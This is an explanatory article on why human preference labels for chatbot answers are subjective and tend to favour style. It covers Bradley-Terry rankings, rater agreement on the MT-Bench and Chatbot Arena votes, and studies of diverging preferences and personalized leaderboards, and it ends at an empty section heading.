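# Why human preference labels are subjective and tilt AI evaluations toward style

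## How choices between two answers become a ranking

In many rankings of AI chatbots, a person reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) and picks the better one, and a formula turns thousands of these choices into a score for each chatbot. Public leaderboards work this way, and developers use the same kind of choice to train their models. The method suits requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a letter or a travel plan. But people often disagree about which answer is better, and when they agree, it is partly because they like long, well formatted, confident and friendly answers. Some researchers think people want different things, others think people overlook errors, and others think good presentation is a legitimate part of a good answer.

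Suppose a user asks a chatbot to adapt a pancake recipe from four people to six, and a rater has to choose between two answers. The original recipe uses 300 g of flour, 2 eggs and 180 ml of milk. The first answer reads, in full, "450 g flour, 3 eggs, 270 ml milk", which is correct. The second opens with a friendly line, lists the ingredients with the quantities in bold, shows each multiplication by 1.5 and adds a tip about letting the batter rest, but it gives the milk as 240 ml, which is 30 ml too little.

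A rater is anyone who judges answers, whether a paid worker, an expert or a volunteer. The rater's choice produces a preference label, which records that the rater judged one answer better than another or called them equal, but not why. A rater who puts accuracy first will choose the short answer. Another may notice the error and still choose the list, reasoning that pancakes survive a slightly thick batter. A third may choose the list because it looks careful, without redoing the sum, and so produce the same label as the second.

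Style is the way an answer presents its content: length, formatting, tone, confidence and flattery. Substance is what an answer says and does: whether it is correct, complete and responsive to the request. One model can be better on style and another on substance. LMSYS is the research group that started the voting website Chatbot Arena. Its post *Does style matter?* describes two hypothetical models, one that is accurate but terse and another that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted answers. The post concludes that the question of which is better has no one-dimensional answer.

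Style and substance are also hard to separate. In the recipe, the list is easier to follow at the stove, so the layout helps the user cook. The second answer shows its working, so a careful reader can find the mistake in the milk. The tip about resting the batter makes the answer both longer and more informative, so it could count as either style or substance.

### Comparing, scoring and ties

In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The alternative is to have the rater score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Scoring requires the rater to apply the same standard to every answer, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that it used comparisons because a consistent grading scale was difficult to set for so many volunteers.

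Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Arena voters can choose a winner, a tie or "both are bad", and the last option in effect judges both answers against a minimum standard. On the same unchanged pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, so voters had become harder to satisfy without changing their view of which model was better.

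A win over a terrible answer produces the same label as a win over an excellent one, so the labels alone don't show whether any of the answers was acceptable. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) tested global scores and pairwise comparisons on synthetic and real data. Global scores gave more reliable overall rankings, though they could underrate strong models that make rare but serious errors. Pairwise comparisons were good at finding strong contenders among models with low global scores, but they needed more votes when ties were frequent.

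Designers of a comparison must also decide whether to allow ties. A tie button lets raters avoid hard decisions, but without one, a rater who finds two answers equally correct has to choose on some other ground, most obviously style. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the voting form for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which expert raters compared chatbots' answers. The form included a tie button, with instructions to use it sparingly.

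Draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. A draw was weak evidence that two models were equally good, because draws depended little on how close the models' ratings were and more on the prompt. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where both models can easily reach the same correct answer.

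### The Bradley-Terry model

Fifty chatbots make 1,225 possible pairs, and a table of 1,225 win rates is not yet a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model reduces the table to one strength score per chatbot. Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b_B − b_A))

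where b_A and b_B are the strengths of models A and B. If the strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and each side wins half the time. Only the gap between the two matters, so adding the same amount to every model's strength changes no prediction. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The basic formula has no room for ties, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post on the site's switch to this method, explains that Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

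Solving the formula for the gap gives b_A − b_B = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A wins. The right-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. If A wins 60% of the time, its odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the gap is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405.

Arena reports this gap on a scale like that of chess ratings, where each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A 60% win rate therefore corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. Arena also adds a constant to bring the scores into the range of chess ratings, and it describes the rescaling as purely cosmetic.

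| Win rate of the stronger model | Odds | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.201 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 70 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 1.099 | 191 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.197 | 382 |

Score gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula puts A 0.81 above C, which means a 69% win rate for A over C, even if the two have never been compared. A leaderboard can therefore rank models that have few or no direct comparisons with each other. This works only if some chain of comparisons links every model to every other, an assumption *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists along with unbiased sampling of the comparisons.

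Fang and colleagues point out that a single scale cannot represent circular preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of strengths reproduces their choices. The formula also doesn't account for why a model wins. A chatbot that wins 60% of its contests through better arithmetic and one that wins 60% through better formatting both end up 70 points above their opponents.

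### Agreement, random error and shared lean

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters, or a rater and an automatic judge, give the same label. Zheng and colleagues define it as the chance that two different raters, picked at random, agree on a randomly picked question. They point out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so their agreement rate is one third. A judge from outside the group who votes A agrees with two of the three. An automatic judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other, without having better judgment than they do.

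Some agreement comes from chance. Two raters who choose at random will match half the time if there are two options, and a third of the time if a tie is a third option. So 80% agreement is more impressive when ties are allowed. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If raters choose each option equally often, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6 with two options and 0.7 with three.

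Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers of set lengths with deliberate errors, and asked paid crowd workers and a team of 20 experts to compare them. The crowd and the experts agreed barely more often than they would have by chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

High agreement does not prove that raters are right, since raters who always chose the longer answer would agree with one another perfectly.

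Random error comes from raters' slips and moods and from chance in which prompts and raters are included, and it averages out with more votes. If the true win rate is 60%, 100 independent votes will usually give a result within about 10 percentage points of it, 1,000 votes within 3, and 10,000 within 1. Even at 1,000 votes, the 3-percentage-point margin equals roughly 20 Arena points in either direction. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. When the leading models are nearly tied, very few votes can decide their order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes, chosen for their influence, was enough to change which model ranked first.

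Collecting more votes does not remove a preference that raters share. Suppose two chatbots are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers and raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time. As votes accumulate, that chatbot's estimated win rate approaches 60%, and its lead in the ranking settles at 70 points. If the ranking is meant to measure accuracy, the win rate should be 50%, and each additional vote makes the wrong figure look more certain. But some of the lead may be deserved if the ranking is meant to measure usefulness and length makes answers more useful.

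Wu and Aji's experiment suggests how large such a lean can be. Among the crowd workers, answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors earned a rating of 1025, while correct answers of about 50 words earned 970, a 55-point gap that corresponds to the erroneous answers winning 58% of the time. The experts, who judged a much smaller sample of 200 comparisons, reversed the order, with 1029 for the short correct answers and 892 for the long erroneous ones. More votes from the same crowd would not have exposed the problem. The short answers had less detail, however, so some workers may have marked them down for incompleteness, which is a matter of substance rather than style.

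### Automatic judges and reward models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. One common way to get more use out of them is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that compares or grades answers in place of a person. The judge receives the prompt, the answers and instructions on what to look for, then returns a verdict. For open-ended prompts, developers usually check whether the verdicts are sound by measuring agreement with human raters, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the gold standard. If those raters tend to favor style, a judge can reach high agreement by favoring it too.

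The evidence conflicts on whether LLM judges do better when they compare answers or score them one at a time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant but attractive features swayed judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored one. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like chatbot answers sound in 47 languages, judges that saw two answers together did better than judges that saw one at a time, even though the task was to grade each answer separately.

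A reward model learns from preference labels to score answers, usually so that another model can train on the scores. It commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it computes a score from the prompt and the answer instead of giving each chatbot a fixed strength. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that people preferred tend to receive higher scores, and it can then score answers that no person has read. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that this step is less straightforward than ranking chatbots. A chatbot on a leaderboard is compared with others thousands of times, whereas each pairing of a prompt with an answer may be compared only once. The reward model therefore has to generalize from features that preferred answers share, which can include length and formatting.

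## The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena votes and how far raters agreed

Researchers studying what people reward in chatbot answers have often returned to two sets of votes from 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected both to test whether a language model could stand in for human raters. They wrote the questions and recruited the raters for MT-Bench, while visitors to the Chatbot Arena website brought their own prompts.

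### The MT-Bench votes

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (finding information in a text), reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A math question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for a value of x that makes f(x) zero. Since f(2) is 0, x = 2 answers the second part. The math answers can be checked against an answer key, but deciding which blog post is better is a matter of judgment.

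Six models answered the questions: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude-v1 from Anthropic, and the much weaker Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B was trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Zheng and colleagues made Vicuna-13B by training LLaMA-13B further on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

Six models form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on both turns of 80 questions gives 2,400 possible comparisons. GPT-4 judged all of them. The dataset's card on Hugging Face lists 3,355 human votes, an average of 1.4 per comparison. Many comparisons therefore have a single human vote, which can't show whether a second person would have agreed.

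The human votes came from 58 people, mostly graduate students at more than ten universities, who each judged at least 20 questions. When Arena released the data, it said the raters had expertise in the topic of each question. But according to the paper, each rater judged a random selection, which could easily have included questions outside their field. Raters earned $20 for 20 questions, which Zheng and colleagues equate to about $35 an hour. At that rate, a rater spent roughly 100 seconds on each question, reading four answers and voting twice.

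Raters got almost the same instructions as the GPT-4 judge. They were to be impartial and choose the assistant that followed the user's instructions and answered the question better. They were to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", and to ignore the order of the answers, the names of the assistants and the length of the responses. The instructions did not rank these factors, so a rater could decide that a detailed answer with one mistake beat a sparse answer with none. Raters also had to credit depth and detail while ignoring length, which is hard because adding detail makes an answer longer.

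Raters could skip up to five questions if they did not feel confident, and they could look at a reference solution for some math and reasoning questions. Both options probably made their votes more reliable than if they had judged every question unaided.

These votes are separate from the better-known MT-Bench score, which involves no human raters. GPT-4 grades each of a model's answers separately from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade over all 160 turns. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 and LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. The *MT-Bench* entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue of AI tests also treats GPT-4's ratings of 34 models as a separate release from the human votes on six models.

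### The Chatbot Arena votes

An Arena visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The visitor can keep chatting until a winner emerges, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors are unpaid and do not need to register. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. About 77% of the conversations were in English. The prompts fell into roughly 600 topics, the largest making up only 1% of the total.

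Arena voters write their own prompts, so they have the advantage over the MT-Bench raters of knowing what they wanted. But they may ask questions whose answers they cannot check. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, so the voters' tastes may differ from those of other users.

Each Arena conversation has one voter, so researchers need a second judge to find out how often two people would agree.

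### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues reported each agreement rate in two ways, once counting ties as a third possible label and once counting only the cases in which both judges picked a winner.

| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges choosing at random | 33% | 50% |
| Two humans, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
| Two humans, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% |
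| GPT-4 and a human, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a human, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| Claude-v1 and an Arena voter | 53% | 84% |

The paper's abstract reports the higher figure, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. This is accurate for cases where both sides chose a winner. On first turns, that was true of 479 of the 721 comparisons between two human votes, so the 81% figure leaves out the other third.

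These counts and percentages can be used to estimate roughly how all 721 cases split. The two raters chose the same winner in about 54% and both called a tie in 9%. In 24%, one rater chose a winner and the other called a tie, and in 13% they chose opposite winners. Raters therefore disagreed about twice as often over whether there was a winner as over which answer it was.

The 81% agreement without ties is more relevant to ranking models on a leaderboard, where opposite winners matter most. The 63% agreement with ties is a better guide to whether a different rater would give the same label. Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between the two figures. If raters use each label equally often, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.62 without ties and about 0.45 with them.

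Leaving out ties also makes automatic judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran each judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Leaving out ties therefore removes every comparison in which the judge's verdict was inconsistent. In the Arena sample without ties, Claude-v1 agreed with voters 84% of the time and GPT-4 87%. But only 48% of Claude-v1's comparisons with voters remained once ties were removed, compared with 63% of GPT-4's. When ties are counted, the gap between the two judges is 11 percentage points.

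Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 and individual humans with the majority human vote on each question, because the agreement rate can favor a judge from outside the group. On first turns with ties counted, GPT-4 matched the majority 67% of the time and individual humans matched it 81% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 90%. The humans had an advantage because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

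### Why unequal models raise agreement

Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement between GPT-4 and humans separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched pairs and rose to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two raters each choose the stronger model's answer with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both choose it or both reject it, so

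agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.6, agreement is 52%, barely above chance. At 0.75 it is 62.5%, and at 0.95 it is 90.5%.

LLaMA-13B appears in five of the 15 MT-Bench pairs, and its failures were often obvious. In one example from the paper, a user asks for three ways in which the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, and the model repeats phrases about increasing the money supply. Almost any rater would reject that answer. If a model as good as GPT-4 had replaced LLaMA-13B, the same raters would probably have agreed less often overall. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to agreement on today's leading models, which are much closer to one another in quality. Arena also directs extra votes to closely matched pairs, because their order is the least certain.

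Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, reanalyzed the MT-Bench comparisons that had at least three human votes, for three pairs of models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often raters used each label, so it gives less credit for agreement when one model nearly always wins.

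| Pair | Comparisons | Votes matching the majority | Alpha | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 52 | 81% | 0.24 | 26 |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 36 | 79% | 0.40 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 38 | 74% | 0.26 | 11 |

The most lopsided pair, Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, had the highest raw agreement and the lowest alpha. GPT-3.5 won 79% of those comparisons, so raters could often match one another by favoring it every time. Across the three pairs, all the raters gave the same label in 51 of 126 comparisons, or 40%. The samples are small, but they suggest that the headline 81% agreement depends a good deal on which models were compared.

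### What raters did when GPT-4 disagreed

During the MT-Bench voting, raters whose choice differed from GPT-4's saw GPT-4's written explanation. They had to call it reasonable and keep their choice, call it reasonable and change their choice, or call it wrong. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

The two percentages imply that in about 41% of cases the rater accepted GPT-4's reasoning and still preferred the other answer. We would expect this if many of the questions had two defensible verdicts. The 34% are harder to interpret. Some raters had presumably missed something, such as an instruction that one answer ignored. In the paper's example, a user wants headlines that handle the ethics of bio-energy carefully, and GPT-4 points out that one assistant's headlines never mention ethics.

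But raters may also have changed their minds because the explanation was fluent and confident. The experiment had no comparison group that saw an equally fluent case for the wrong answer, so it cannot show whether raters were corrected or merely persuaded. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better, which would follow only if most of the changes were corrections.

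### Agreement does not prove validity

If every rater independently picks the longer of two answers 90% of the time, regardless of content, two raters will both pick the longer one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick the shorter one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They will agree 82% of the time, about as often as the MT-Bench raters did.

Correcting for chance does not expose the problem. If the longer answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 for the MT-Bench raters. More generally, Elangovan and colleagues note that agreement measures were designed to detect random errors and cannot detect errors that raters share.

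None of this shows that the MT-Bench raters chose by length. They could have agreed 81% of the time because they judged carefully or because they shared a habit, such as favoring longer answers, and we would need evidence beyond the votes to know which.

For Arena, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students act as experts and judge randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students spent 3 to 5 minutes on each battle, checking facts with search engines and other resources. They did not know which model had written which answer.

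| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. They say the crowd and the experts disagreed 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the experts disagreed with each other, mainly because some voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This gap was about 14 points against Llama-2-13B but about 1 point against GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the second expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the first expert.

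The crowd and the experts both preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall in both pairings, but the experts preferred it more strongly. Its win rates were 82.5% to 89.4% with the experts, compared with 81.2% and 76.3% with the crowd. In this sample, voters' oversights narrowed GPT-4-Turbo's lead without reversing it. If two models were nearly equal in strength, the same oversights could change which one ranked higher.

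### The charge that style came before correctness

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which tests LLM judges on answers with known correctness, criticized MT-Bench and two similar datasets more sharply. It argued that such datasets suffer from the subjectivity of human evaluation and put stylistic differences before factual and logical correctness. Siyuan Zhuang and Ion Stoica worked on both JudgeBench and MT-Bench.

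Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first ask whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the answers are still tied. If asked for the capital of Spain, a chatbot that replies "Barcelona" has at least attempted the question, whereas "1+1=2" is true but useless. People can judge instruction-following and style fairly easily, but checking a proof or a program takes knowledge and time. As questions get harder, raters may therefore choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. This prediction is reasonable, but Tan and colleagues do not support it with a count of MT-Bench votes.

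The votes alone can neither confirm nor refute this. Each MT-Bench record holds the two conversations, the turn, the judge and the winner. It has no field for whether either answer was correct or for the rater's reasons, although the instructions told raters to begin with a short explanation. The Arena records add details such as language and time, but they also contain a single overall vote. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in one measure and that a fuller evaluation would separate them.

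Some indirect evidence suggests that the substance of answers mattered a lot. Vicuna-13B was trained on ChatGPT conversations and could imitate their style, but it was much weaker at reasoning than the commercial models. It won 47.5% of its humanities comparisons, but only 20.1% in reasoning and 18.0% in math. These rates should have been similar if presentation had decided most verdicts. The paper does not specify whether humans or GPT-4 gave these verdicts, though it reports that overall win rates from the two were close. The reference solutions may also have helped raters spot wrong answers in math.

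Other evidence in the same paper points toward style, but it comes from GPT-4's scores. Training a smaller LLaMA model on 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. They assumed that people would prefer it too, but the human votes did not cover this model. The training may also have taught the model to follow instructions, which is a matter of substance as well as style.

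*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers took the MT-Bench and Arena votes on 1,367 math and logic questions and had three language models score the answers on 12 attributes, including correctness, completeness, conciseness and grammar. The three lead authors scored a random sample by hand. The researchers then trained a program to predict the human votes from the scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to its predictions.

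Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors. Correctness was the strongest for MT-Bench when the analysis used the lead authors' own scores. This counts against the idea that raters ignored whether answers were right. But Li and colleagues defined plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", and it was the strongest predictor in both datasets when GPT-4o did the scoring. A correct answer usually also sounds right, so the analysis cannot cleanly separate the two. The analysis also did not measure formatting, tone or confidence, and its correctness scores were opinions that nobody had checked against known answers.

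A better test would count how often raters chose the right answer when the other answer was wrong. No published study appears to have done this for the MT-Bench votes. It would require grading only 360 answers, since six models each answered 30 two-turn questions in math, coding and reasoning.

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that come with MT-Bench, and some of them need correcting. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that 15 of the 40 reference answers for math and reasoning had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* announcement (2024) reported wrong references or flawed questions in nearly a quarter of the math, reasoning and coding examples. If the raters in 2023 saw the same references, some may have marked down correct answers that did not match them.

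Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the math and reasoning references and had experts grade 240 new answers for correctness. Those answers came from six other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the expert grades and the 2023 votes have no answers in common.

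## The view that people want different things and one label hides it

When two raters disagree about which travel blog post is better, both may be accurately reporting what they want. On this view, much of the disagreement in preference labels is information, and combining the votes into one majority label discards it. The majority label is answer A whether six of ten raters chose it or all ten did.

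Rankings can hide disagreement in the same way. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six imaginary models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A second population consists of ten equal groups with different rankings, chosen so that every pair of models splits the users 60 to 40, as in the first. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the pairwise results, so it produces the same ranking for both populations, with a first and f last. If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favorite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least.

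### Causes of disagreement

How often this happens depends on why raters disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, notes that causes interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently.

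*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the answers in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

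The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example prompt | Difference between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Pretend to be a database server | One describes itself as a server, the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
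| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? | 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | Numbered points or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | Two different nonsense poems | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | What is Schrödinger's cat? | More or less technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | One rejects the practice, the other lists ways | 16% | 0% |
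| Capabilities | A sum written in garbled characters | One gives up, the other offers an interpretation | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | One refuses, the other engages | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question with a prejudiced premise | One discusses the premise, the other corrects it | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Find a generator of a mathematical group | One names a method for finding prime numbers instead | 14% | 24% |

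Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research had found that raters favor longer answers on average, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that individuals often differ in how much detail they want. Both can be true, since a group favors longer answers on average if 60% of its raters choose the longer answer and 40% choose the shorter one.

Differences in values produce disagreements that fact-checking cannot resolve. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others a secular reply about how healing takes time.

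The table leaves out many disagreements between nearly equal answers, because the researchers removed pairs where every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference. Such pairs may be common, since models often write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. A rater choosing between two river metaphors may have almost no reason to prefer either, so a split vote would be weak evidence that raters' tastes differ.

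Errors in the answers contributed to disagreement in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters may have missed a mistake that others caught, or noticed it and thought it minor, like the missing milk in the pancake recipe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that personal preferences, rather than rater mistakes, explain most disagreements. But they inferred the causes by reading the answers, and a 300-word difference in length is much easier to spot than a wrong algorithm, so the true share of errors could be higher.

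The way researchers pose the question also affects which answers divide raters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label the same 720 pairs of answers in two formats. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5, and at another time they chose between the two answers and rated the size of the difference. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. But the strongest disagreements mostly fell on different items, with an overlap of 0.25 between the two sets, where 1 would mean identical sets.

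Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators. The annotators they compare are humans and small language models, so the study does not show that different groups of people disagree about different items. Chance may also explain part of the low overlap. Only two students labeled each item, so one careless answer could create a strong disagreement. Even the same student's preferences matched across the two formats only 60% of the time.

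### Rankings for individual users

If people want different things, the best model for one person may not be the best for another. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), using a public set of Chatbot Arena votes from 13,383 users. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times.

They did this with both the Bradley-Terry model and Elo, the rating system from chess. Elo starts every model at the same score and adjusts the scores of the two models compared in each vote. In this study, each adjustment was at most 32 points, and an unexpected win changed the scores more than an expected one. The researchers then compared each personal ranking with the overall ranking, using only models that the user had voted on. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated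 orders and −1 for opposite ones.

The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for choosing a model.

These users submitted an average of 59 prompts each. Since every vote compares two models and the dataset covers 20, a typical user saw each model about six times. A model with a true win rate of 50% will win at most one or at least five of six comparisons 22% of the time. Draws, which are common on Arena, leave even fewer decisive votes per model.

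As a rough calculation, suppose all users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six comparisons per model, chance would add noise with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The personal rankings would then have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ranking. The Elo result of 0.43 is lower, so users' tastes may also differ, but noise could explain much of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

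The Bradley-Terry result is harder to trust. Both formulas used the same votes, and the Elo result shows that those votes reflected much of the common order. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away. However, Bradley-Terry is unstable when there are few votes. If a model has won its only comparison, the basic formula sets no upper limit on its strength, whereas Elo can raise its rating by at most 32 points. The study's narrow confidence intervals apply to the average correlation across users, so they do not show that any one person's ranking is reliable.

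A direct test would split each user's votes in half and use each half to rank the models separately. If personal tastes are real and stable, a user's two rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble other users' rankings.

Gârbacea and colleagues offer some other evidence that the differences are real. They trained a program to predict a user's model scores from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Its error was 35% lower for Elo scores and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores than if it had predicted the average for everyone. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had also used those users to choose the program's design, which tends to make results look better. The differences may also reflect what people ask for more than what they like, since a programmer and a poet with the same taste in answers could still need different models.

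### Rankings for groups

Pooling the votes of similar users reduces the noise. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) used about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models to fit separate rankings by language, language family and task. The top five models' positions changed considerably between language families. Grok-4, for example, was among the top five overall but last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A separate ranking can help these users even if they share everyone else's tastes, because a model may write worse Arabic than English.

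Moondra and colleagues also looked for a small set of rankings that would fit most votes. A ranking covers a vote if the probability it assigns to the actual winner meets a chosen threshold. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold.

This comparison exaggerates how well five rankings describe people. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicted it, so the ranking is chosen after the result is known. If the threshold were 50%, any ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote, even votes cast by coin toss. Some of the separate rankings also rest on as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model. Still, grouping votes by language separated the models much more clearly than grouping them at random, which suggests that language matters. The Arena data did not identify voters, and Moondra and colleagues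 acknowledge that they could not distinguish differences between people from one person's inconsistency.

### Reward models and LLM judges on divided votes

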